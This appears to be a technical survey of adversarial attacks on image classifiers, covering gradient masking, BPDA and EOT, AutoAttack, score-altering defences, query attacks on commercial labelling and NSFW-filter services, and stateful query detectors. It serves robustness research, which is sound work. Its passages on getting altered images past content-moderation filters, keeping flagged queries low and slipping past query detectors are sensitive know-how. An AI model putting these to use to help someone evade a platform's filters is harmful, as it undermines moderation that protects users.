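A query attack usually succeeds where a gradient attack fails because of gradient masking, in which the model's gradient is useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced masking to three properties of defences. Steps that are non-differentiable or numerically unstable make the gradient missing or wrong. Random steps make it differ from one pass to the next. Very long computations make it vanish or explode. Masking can also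 arise in an undefended network if training pushes the logits so far apart that the scores saturate at 0 and 1.

### A logit gap of 120

Multiplying both logits of the three-input classifier by 800 doesn't change the label of any input, but it increases the gap between the logits at the starting point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) from 0.15 to 120.

As with the cat picture, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Here its size is about e^−120, or 8 × 10^−53, times that of the margin's gradient, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. FGSM takes the sign of each entry, and the sign of zero is zero, so the input doesn't change. A thousand steps of PGD from the same point don't change it either. A random start helps only if it lands where the margin is much smaller.

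A score-based attacker has nearly the same problem, because a service that returns 32-bit scores gives exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. Lowering x1 by 0.05 cuts the gap from 120 to 40, but the correct class still scores 1. SimBA checks only that score, so it would discard this helpful step. An attacker who also checks the other class might see its score rise from 0 to 4 × 10^−18, if the service reports such small numbers.

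The scaling makes no difference to a decision-based attacker, who gets the same answer to every query as before.

A white-box attacker can solve the problem by using the logit margin as the loss. Its gradient is (1,600, −800, 400), and one sign step moves the input to (0.45, 0.55, 0.45), where the margin is −20 and the classifier gives the wrong class a score above 0.99999999.

The same thing happened in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests networks that read ballots. The networks often returned scores of exactly 1 and 0, and for two of them the attack's gradient was zero. The paper attributes this to the limited precision of floating-point numbers, and a modified DLR loss solved the problem.

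### Steps without a derivative, and random steps

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, every value between 0.6 and 0.7 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel almost never changes the code, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere. But the code changes at 0.7, so an attacker who moves the pixel past that point changes the network's input.

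Athalye and colleagues get around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass uses the real encoding, and the backward pass uses the derivative of a ramp that approximates it. If a step changes the picture only slightly, as JPEG compression does, the backward pass can treat its output as equal to its input. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. The approximation should be used only in the backward pass, because using it in both passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

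Randomised defences, such as resizing and padding each picture at random, need a different remedy because one gradient describes only one random draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from several draws before each step. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, so each step took ten times as many passes.

They tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The table gives the accuracy under attack for four of the seven.

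| Defence | What spoiled the gradient | Under earlier attacks | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | no derivative | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | no derivative | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the picture from patches or sampled pixels, ImageNet | no derivative, randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
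| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | long computation | 46% | 9% |

PixelDefend cleans each picture with a generative model before classifying it, and BPDA skips that stage in the backward pass. The paper that introduced random resizing described an attack over many random draws as computationally impossible, but EOT reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

Only two defences, adversarial training and a variant of it, did not rely on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce either below its published accuracy. Plain adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, so adding thermometer encoding to it had made the model easier to attack.

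### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A query attack or a transfer attack does better than a white-box attack.
- The attack fails on some pictures even with no limit on the change.
- Random guessing within the bound, with 100,000 samples or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
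- A much larger bound doesn't raise the success rate.

The third sign is the easiest to check. With no limit on the changes, an attacker could turn every picture into the same grey square, which can have only one label, so an attack that still fails on many pictures isn't working. The second sign was already visible in the thermometer paper's own results, where a transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67% and the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. In the ballot tests, one network showed a version of the fifth sign: APGD's results did not change steadily as the bound grew.

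A defence can mask its gradient without showing any of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject noise. Randomness can hide the second sign because it misleads query attacks too. On one randomised CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that Square Attack left accuracy at 78.6% even when it averaged 20 outputs per candidate, while APGD with averaged gradients left it at 48.8%.

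A more direct check is to replace the gradient with random noise and run the attack again. *Keep It Real* (2025) does this for a defence that compresses each image before classifying it. The attack did about as well with noise as with the gradient, so the gradient had contributed almost nothing.

### Square Attack against white-box attacks

Square Attack changes patches of the picture and keeps each change that lowers the margin, so it needs no gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it under an ℓ2 bound on the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. PGD was known to work badly in this setting. The table shows the model's accuracy under each attack.

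| ℓ2 bound | PGD, one run | PGD, 100 restarts | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

At a bound of 2.5, a tester who relied on PGD with 100 restarts would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by more than 33 percentage points. Bandits, which estimates the gradient from scores, also did much worse than Square Attack. Even an accurate estimate of a masked gradient gives a useless direction, so a query attack that doesn't estimate gradients is a better choice for detecting masking.

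Restarts can make up for poor gradients, but they take a lot of computation. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked two MNIST models whose training had kept the logits small or similar. The models' accuracies were 62.4% and 70.6% under a single run of PGD, 4.1% and 5.0% under PGD with 10,000 restarts, and 6.1% and 2.6% under one run of Square Attack with at most 20,000 queries.

The differences were much smaller on MNIST models that many researchers had already attacked. Using up to a million queries per picture (50 runs of 20,000), Square Attack reduced the lowest known accuracy under attack for one model from 93.33% to 92.58%. On another model, it came within 0.12 points of the best white-box result.

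### Why AutoAttack includes a query attack

AutoAttack, the test suite that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps;
- APGD with a targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps on each of nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change, with the same nine targets;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models. The table shows the accuracy that five of them kept under attack, and each model is named after its paper's first author.

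| Model | Unaltered pictures | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
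| Jang, MNIST | 98.5% | 94.1% | 93.6% | 94.7% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

On Mądry's model, Square Attack does clearly worse than the gradient attacks, as usual. Atzmon's model is the saturated network mentioned earlier, whose cross-entropy gradient was almost entirely zero. Pang's model looks robust under cross-entropy but has no robustness under the DLR loss. On Xiao's model, FAB never succeeded and Square Attack did better than every gradient attack.

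Square Attack beat APGD with cross-entropy on seven of the 28 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ tests, but APGD with the targeted DLR loss beat Square Attack on six of those seven. On those six, a tester who had used only cross-entropy could have learned from Square Attack that the model was less robust than it seemed, but would have needed a better loss to measure its robustness accurately. On eight of the nine MNIST models, by contrast, Square Attack left accuracy 0.6 to 5.6 points lower than any of the three gradient attacks did.

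Combining the attacks also helps when none of them fails badly, because they may succeed on different images. On all but one of the 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure, and on 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public benchmark of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it because masked gradients had inflated many earlier results. Accuracy under PGD with a fixed step size also remains a common measure, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) cautions that such results depend heavily on the attack's settings and code.

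Masking is still a problem in recent work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with its own testing software, cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some settings of batch size and learning rate. It also describes tests showing that defences that clean images with a diffusion model had looked stronger than they were, because they had been evaluated with wrong gradients and only one random cleaning. AutoAttack's fixed settings can't correct an error in how the tester computes the gradient, so testing a defence with random or non-differentiable steps also requires EOT or BPDA.

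Cinà and colleagues add that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. A weak attack could therefore lead someone to certify a vulnerable model.

### Defences that alter the scores

Three defences from 2026 leave the network unchanged but alter the scores it returns, keeping the same class ranked first. They are meant to mislead score-based attacks without reducing the model's accuracy.

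*Dashed Line Defense* changes the margin between the top two classes. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 and each interval into narrow bands. Let t be the start of the interval and r the distance of the true margin from t. In half of the bands the reported margin is t + 1.8 + 0.7r, which rises with the true margin. In the bands between them it is t + 1.8 − 0.3r, which falls as the true margin rises. Suppose an attack finds four candidates in this order:

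| True margin | Reported margin | Attack's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 3.83 | start |
| 2.8 | 0.96 | keep |
| 2.5 | 3.55 | reject |
| 2.3 | 1.11 | reject |

The last two candidates are closer to the boundary than the second, but the attack rejects both. Every smaller positive margin is now reported as more than 0.96, so the attack makes no progress until a single change makes the true margin negative. The reported margin never falls below t, so the label stays the same.

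Square Attack reduced a WideResNet-50's accuracy on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures to 1.6% without the defence and 72.3% with it, using an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The most successful of the attacks adapted to the defence reduced accuracy to 60.9%. This is a weak test of the defence, because the same adapted attack only reduced accuracy to 58.1% on the undefended network. A stronger attack might lower the defended figure further.

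*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a new random positive number for each query. For the cat picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the margin between the top two scores is 0.42 without scaling. A factor of 0.5 makes it 0.20 and a factor of 10 makes it 0.9999, so an attacker can't tell whether a change in the margin comes from the picture or from the factor.

On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, multiplying the logits by factors between 0.5 and 10 reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 59.6%. A range of 0.5 to 1,000 reduced it to 48.5%. With the wider range, a logit gap of 1 usually becomes a gap of hundreds, and the scores saturate as they did in the three-input example, so the service returns little more than a label. The successful attacks averaged 14 queries, compared with 74 on the undefended model. Most of them probably succeeded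 with one of their first random patterns, before the scores mattered, so changing the scores cannot prevent them.

The scaling also makes the scores less useful to honest users. On a CIFAR-10 model, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and 4.5% with the wider one. Attackers can recover part of the signal by averaging repeated answers, but this takes more queries.

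*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes a defence that uses no randomness. For each query, the service computes the network's gradients, then searches for scores that stay close to the true ones, keep the same top class and point an attacker away from the true gradient. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries, this reduced Square Attack's success rate in the ℓ∞ norm from 99.4% to 30.7%, while random scaling reduced it to 47.3%. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the rate fell from 97.9% to 33.8%. The defence adds about 15% to the computing time of each answer.

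It also distorts the scores more than the other methods in that comparison. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to a picture's scores added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling. That average exceeds the method's own limit of 0.5, possibly because the method adjusts the scores after the search to make them valid again and restore the original label.

The paper's explanation seems incomplete. On ten ImageNet pictures, the direction implied by the altered scores was often about 50 degrees from the true gradient. Following such a direction still lowers the margin at 64% of the fastest possible rate. For random search with very small steps, the paper's theorem implies that a 50-degree error makes about 28% of decisions wrong, compared with half for pure guessing. Errors of this size should slow an attack, but they hardly account for a fall from 99.4% to 30.7%. Sudden jumps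 in the reported scores may also contribute.

None of these defences moves the decision boundary, so every adversarial example for the original network also fools the defended one. A white-box attacker can remove the added step and attack the original logits, while a decision-based attacker receives the same answers as before. *Dashed Line Defense* states that its defence has no effect on decision-based attacks, and *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges the same limitation.

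*Random Logit Scaling* justifies its focus on score-based attacks by arguing that decision-based attacks need many more queries, but newer untargeted attacks such as DPAttack have weakened that argument. Tests of a service that returns scores should therefore include a decision-based attack. If the decision-based attack does better than the score-based one, the scores are misleading.

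## Tests on commercial classification services

In a laboratory test, even a decision-based attacker knows which classes exist and the network's input image size, and nobody charges for queries or closes the account. Someone testing a commercial service usually has none of these advantages.

The first difficulty is knowing which labels a service can return. Google Cloud Vision published no list of its classes when Ilyas and colleagues attacked it, and the number of labels it returned varied from picture to picture. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that Baidu's service recognises more than 100,000 categories. A targeted attacker can't assume that the label they want exists, and may first have to find a picture that already receives it.

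### Changes to the picture before classification

A service may resize, crop or compress a picture before the network receives it, and the attacker can't see these steps. Suppose a service shrinks a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging, so that each new pixel combines about 20 old ones. If an attack has moved every old value up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the changes cancel, and a typical new value changes by only 0.011. The changes survive much better if the attack moves all the values within a patch in the same direction and the patches are considerably wider than five pixels.

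Sitawarin and colleagues have studied how decision-based attacks should deal with such preprocessing. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, adopted some of their optimisations but were also limited by the precision of image files. RayS normally locates the decision boundary to within 0.001, but two image files that differ at all do so by at least one brightness step, or about 0.004. On a commercial service, they had to use that coarser precision. RayS could then detect a better direction only if it shortened the distance by a whole step, so it ended with larger changes to the image than in the laboratory.

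### Rate limits and prices

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists the rate limits of three face-recognition services. Microsoft's Azure Face allowed 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. Amazon Rekognition allowed 25 to 100 a second for operations such as detecting faces, and Face++ started at about 3 a second. At 20 requests a minute, 23 queries take just over a minute and a million take nearly 35 days.

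Rate limits stop only attacks that need many queries. *JevBreak* (2026) makes the same point about models that choose between fixed answers. Its score-guided attack never needed more than 251 calls, and the paper notes that sixty calls spread over a day can look like ordinary traffic.

At Clarifai's 2018 price of about $2,400 per million queries, the median targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues on Inception-v3 would have cost $28 if the attacker could see all the class scores, $119 with only the top score, and about $6,500 with only the label.

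More recent prices are similar. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), 121 queries cost an estimated $0.15 on GPT-5 and $0.21 on both Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, or $1.27 to $1.76 per 1,000 queries. The comparison is rough because these are general models that read images and text, not dedicated classifiers.

### Early tests on Clarifai and Google

In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) attacked Clarifai's filter for "not safe for work" (NSFW) pictures, such as nudes, and its content moderation model. Clarifai returned a score for every category, so this was a score-based attack. They used the logarithms of the scores to estimate the gradient for one random group of pixel values at a time.

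The attack fooled the NSFW filter on 20 of 21 pictures (95.2%), with about 200 queries and one minute for each. With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval is about 77% to 99%, and it assumes a random sample, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues chose the pictures themselves. Their example for the moderation model is a photograph of a syringe and a white drug. After 197 queries and a change of at most 16 brightness steps (0.063 of the full range), the model's label changed from "drug", with a score of 1.0, to "safe", with a score of 0.67.

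The attack probably depended on Clarifai's precise scores. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the scores of their own laboratory models to two decimal places, the success rate fell to 28% or less. They also point out that many companies may rent the same model. An attacker can open an account with the provider, prepare an image there and use it against another customer, which gets around any upload limits that customer has set.

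Ilyas and colleagues ran a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision using partial scores. They took a photograph of skiers, which the service had labelled "skiing" and "ski", and chose "dog" as the target, a label that didn't appear in the original results. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and altered it to resemble the skiing photograph until every pixel value was within 0.1 of the original. The service then ranked "Dog" first at 91%, though it still returned "Snow" at 84% and "Winter" at 67%.

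This one picture shows that a targeted attack on a large commercial service was possible in 2018, but Ilyas and colleagues give neither a success rate nor a query count for it. For comparison, they cite an earlier test on Clarifai in which only 18% of targeted examples made using a group of surrogate models fooled the service.

Some tests on commercial platforms are easier than they sound. Ilyas and colleagues mention attacks by Papernot and colleagues on Google's Cloud Prediction API, a different product that trained a model on the customer's data. Papernot's group had supplied small datasets such as MNIST, so the target was a simple digit classifier running on Google's computers.

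### DPAttack on four services

In 2026, Liu and colleagues ran untargeted label-only attacks on the image-labelling services of Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, using random images from ImageNet's validation set. They compared DPAttack only with ADBA, its strongest competitor, because the services charge fees. Each table cell gives the success rate and the median number of queries among successful attacks.

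| ℓ∞ bound and attack | Imagga | Google | Tencent | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, ADBA | 83% / 61 | 53% / 26 | 33% / 25 | 65% / 25 |
| 0.05, DPAttack, fixed block size | 90% / 6 | 91% / 22 | 67% / 10 | 88% / 9 |
| 0.05, DPAttack, block size chosen per picture | 100% / 23 | 100% / 21 | 75% / 23 | 90% / 21 |
| 0.1, ADBA | 99% / 41 | 68% / 24 | 56% / 33 | 80% / 24 |
| 0.1, DPAttack, fixed block size | 100% / 4 | 94% / 7 | 100% / 14 | 98% / 7 |
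| 0.1, DPAttack, block size chosen per picture | 100% / 16 | 100% / 15 | 97% / 17 | 99% / 16 |

DPAttack's medians lie between 4 and 23. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 23 queries would cost less than six cents.

The table doesn't include the query budget. On Google, Tencent and Baidu, ADBA's successful attacks averaged 26 to 35 queries, close to its average of 32 on ResNet-50 with a budget of 50. The budget on these three services was therefore probably a few dozen queries, and ADBA might have done much better with a larger budget.

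The number of pictures is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues generally used 200 per test, but they do not give a separate figure for the commercial tests. All 24 success rates are whole percentages, which would be very unlikely with 200 pictures unless they rounded the results. With 100 pictures, the standard error of the 75% success rate on Tencent would be 4.3 percentage points. That is small compared with most of DPAttack's leads over ADBA, but not compared with the gap between DPAttack's two versions on Tencent.

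### What counted as success

Liu and colleagues generally count an attack as successful if the top label is no longer the correct one. This rule is easy to apply to a network trained on ImageNet, because the network and the test pictures use the same 1,000 classes. A commercial service has its own labels, and Liu and colleagues don't explain in their account of the commercial tests how they matched these with ImageNet's.

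The choice of rule for counting an attack as successful could change the results a great deal. For the altered ski picture, Google's second label was "Dog Like Mammal", at 87%, just behind "Dog". If an attack swapped two such labels, a strict reading of the rule would count it as a success, even though the service still recognised the animal. This might explain why DPAttack fooled Google on every picture with an average of 19 queries, but fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on only 55% of pictures within 50 queries. Another possible explanation is that Google's service is more fragile than ResNet-50. The published figures are not enough to tell which is correct.

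*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* tested a transfer attack on Baidu with 60 pictures and measured success in two ways. It used the usual rule, that the highest-scoring label must be wrong, and a stricter one, that the correct label must be missing from the top five. The stricter rule makes a swap between near-synonyms much less likely to count.

Services also mislabel many unaltered pictures, by researchers' scoring. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), Alibaba labelled 81.3% of the original pictures correctly, Huawei 64.3%, Baidu 48.5% and Tencent 47.0%. A test on Tencent that included the mislabelled pictures would start with a 53% success rate before any picture was altered. *VisualJevBench* (2026), which tests a commercial service that answers questions about pictures, avoids this by counting only inputs that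 the service answered correctly before the attack. It also names the version it tested, jev-1.14.0, which readers need to know to tell whether a later test used the same model.

The same 2025 comparison tested attacks that do not query the target while preparing the pictures. GRA, a transfer attack from 2023, reduced Alibaba's accuracy from 81.3% to 25.3% and Tencent's from 47.0% to 17.5%. The paper's own attack reduced average accuracy across the four services by a further 6 percentage points.

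### Queries that raise an alarm

An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter faces a cost that the query count leaves out. Each time the filter recognises the picture, the operator may block it, slow the account down or close it. Debenedetti and colleagues call such queries flagged and write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one.

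Older label-only attacks do badly by this measure. In tests on a ResNet-50 that treated the original label as the forbidden one, between 50% and 84% of their queries were flagged. HopSkipJump samples on both sides of the decision boundary, so about half its queries return the original label. RayS had 74% of its queries flagged, because it makes a flagged query for each direction it rejects.

An attack can reduce the number of flags by using more queries. A binary search for the boundary has about half its queries flagged. A search that starts with a picture the filter accepts and approaches the boundary in small steps is flagged only once, at the end, but needs many more queries.

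Debenedetti and colleagues tested such a version of RayS on a commercial NSFW detector, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another filter had confidently classed as NSFW. The detector returned a score from 1 to 5, and they counted 4 and 5 as flagged. Earlier label-only tests on commercial systems, including those of the Boundary Attack and QEBA, used only three to five pictures.

Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median ℓ∞ change of 32 brightness steps (0.125). The modified version needed 311, with 79 flagged. Using 86 more queries to avoid 93 flags is worthwhile if a flag is at least as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query. A change of 32 steps is noticeable, but it did not alter what the pictures showed.

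Every query to this detector cost the same and no account was banned, so the effect of bans had to be estimated from other platforms' rules. Meta's published rules block an account from posting for a day after seven violations. By that standard, an attacker would need 25 accounts for 172 flags and 12 for 79. From the rules of Facebook and Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues guessed that one flagged query is as bad for the attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones.

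Even at that ratio, avoiding flags doesn't always lower the total cost. On ImageNet in the ℓ2 norm, their modified HopSkipJump cut flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised unflagged queries from about 800 to more than a million. By the cost formula, the modified attack is cheaper only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 ordinary queries, which is well within the range they guessed.

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea to attacks that minimise the total cost for any ratio, and reports that they outperform the modified attacks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that such savings may not be enough, because even a few hundred flagged queries would alert a defender.

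### Detectors that remember earlier queries

An operator can look for query attacks by comparing each new query with earlier ones, even if no single query looks suspicious. An early detector compared queries within each account, while Blacklight, from 2022, compares them across all accounts. Blacklight rounds the pixel values, cuts the picture into short pieces and turns each piece into a fingerprint. It raises an alarm if enough fingerprints match those of an earlier picture.

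Liu and colleagues tested the detector Blacklight against six older attacks on a vision transformer. It detected five of them every time and the sixth in 95% of cases, after an average of 2 to 11 queries. It also detected unmodified DPAttack on more than three-quarters of pictures, after 16 to 20 queries, but never detected a version that Liu and colleagues had altered to evade it. Some published attacks have also avoided such detectors.

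False alarms are also a problem, because honest customers send similar pictures too. A security camera, for example, may send thousands of stills of the same empty corridor. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* deals with this by also examining the history of the scores, or soft labels. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers, so the score of the original class tends to drift, whereas a camera's pictures don't depend on the service's answers.

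The detector works in two phases:

1. Collect queries that resemble one another, using a randomised comparison of small pieces of each picture.
2. When a group reaches 15 queries, take the class predicted for the first one, list that class's score for every query in order and test whether neighbouring scores are correlated.

The second phase uses the Ljung–Box test, which in its standard form computes

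Q = n(n + 2) · Σ r_k²/(n − k)

for n scores, where r_k is the correlation between scores k places apart and the sum runs over the chosen values of k. For 15 scores and k = 1 only, a correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.6. Independent scores would produce a value that high about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.73, which chance would exceed about 39% of the time. The detector raises an alarm below 2.5%.

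The operator can run this test even if customers see only labels, because the network still computes the scores internally.

The main comparison used 100 sequences of 50 queries for each of four kinds of traffic. The attacks were the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, a variant of HopSkipJump, Square Attack and SimBA. The table shows how many of the 100 ImageNet sequences each detector flagged.

| Detector | Attacks | Random pictures | Noisy copies of one picture | Camera stills |
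|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-phase detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second experiment mixed the attack queries with about 7,000 harmless pictures, including 2,000 camera stills. The new detector's false-positive rate on ImageNet was 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight at its default settings. The paper defines this rate once as a share of harmless queries and once as a share of alarms. Under the first definition, a service that receives a million ordinary pictures a day would get 60,000 false alarms, though few services receive so many camera stills.

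The detector took an average of 20 queries to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, which is early enough to stop the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump. But DPAttack's median query count for a successful attack on commercial services ranged from 4 to 23, and the detector's second phase doesn't begin until it has 15 queries. The study didn't test DPAttack or ADBA, but many of their attacks would probably finish before this detector flagged them. Pure transfer attacks leave no sequence of queries to detect.

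### Services built on published weights

An attacker can have white-box access to a service with a private interface if the service runs a model whose weights anyone can download. The attacker must know which model it is and be able to reproduce the preprocessing, and the service must use the weights unchanged. The attacker can then compute the gradient on their own copy and send the service only the finished adversarial image, so hidden scores, rate limits and query detectors offer almost no protection.

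If the operator has trained a published model further, or if the preprocessing is unknown, the published version is only a surrogate for the deployed model, though probably a very good one. A tester can check whether the two match by sending a few ordinary pictures to the service and comparing the returned scores with the local copy's. If the scores agree to several decimal places on varied pictures, the two are almost certainly the same model, and the tester should report white-box results as well as query counts.

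### Do real attackers use these methods?

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from universities and industry, looked for attacks outside research and could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It adds that the most practical attacks on these detectors are simple blind changes, which need neither knowledge of the model nor queries.

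Both papers are about network traffic, where an attacker can rarely query the detector and can't change the data as freely as pixels. An image service that answers anyone with an account is much easier to attack by query. The finding is also about gradients, which an attacker doesn't need when sending altered images until one gets through. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point about its own gradient attack on a deployed detector, and assumes that a real attacker might run much the same search but choose the changes to try at random.

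The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. An operator sees the pictures its filter blocked but may never notice an altered one that passed. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that platforms also publish few details of their filters, so outsiders have little chance of learning about such attacks.
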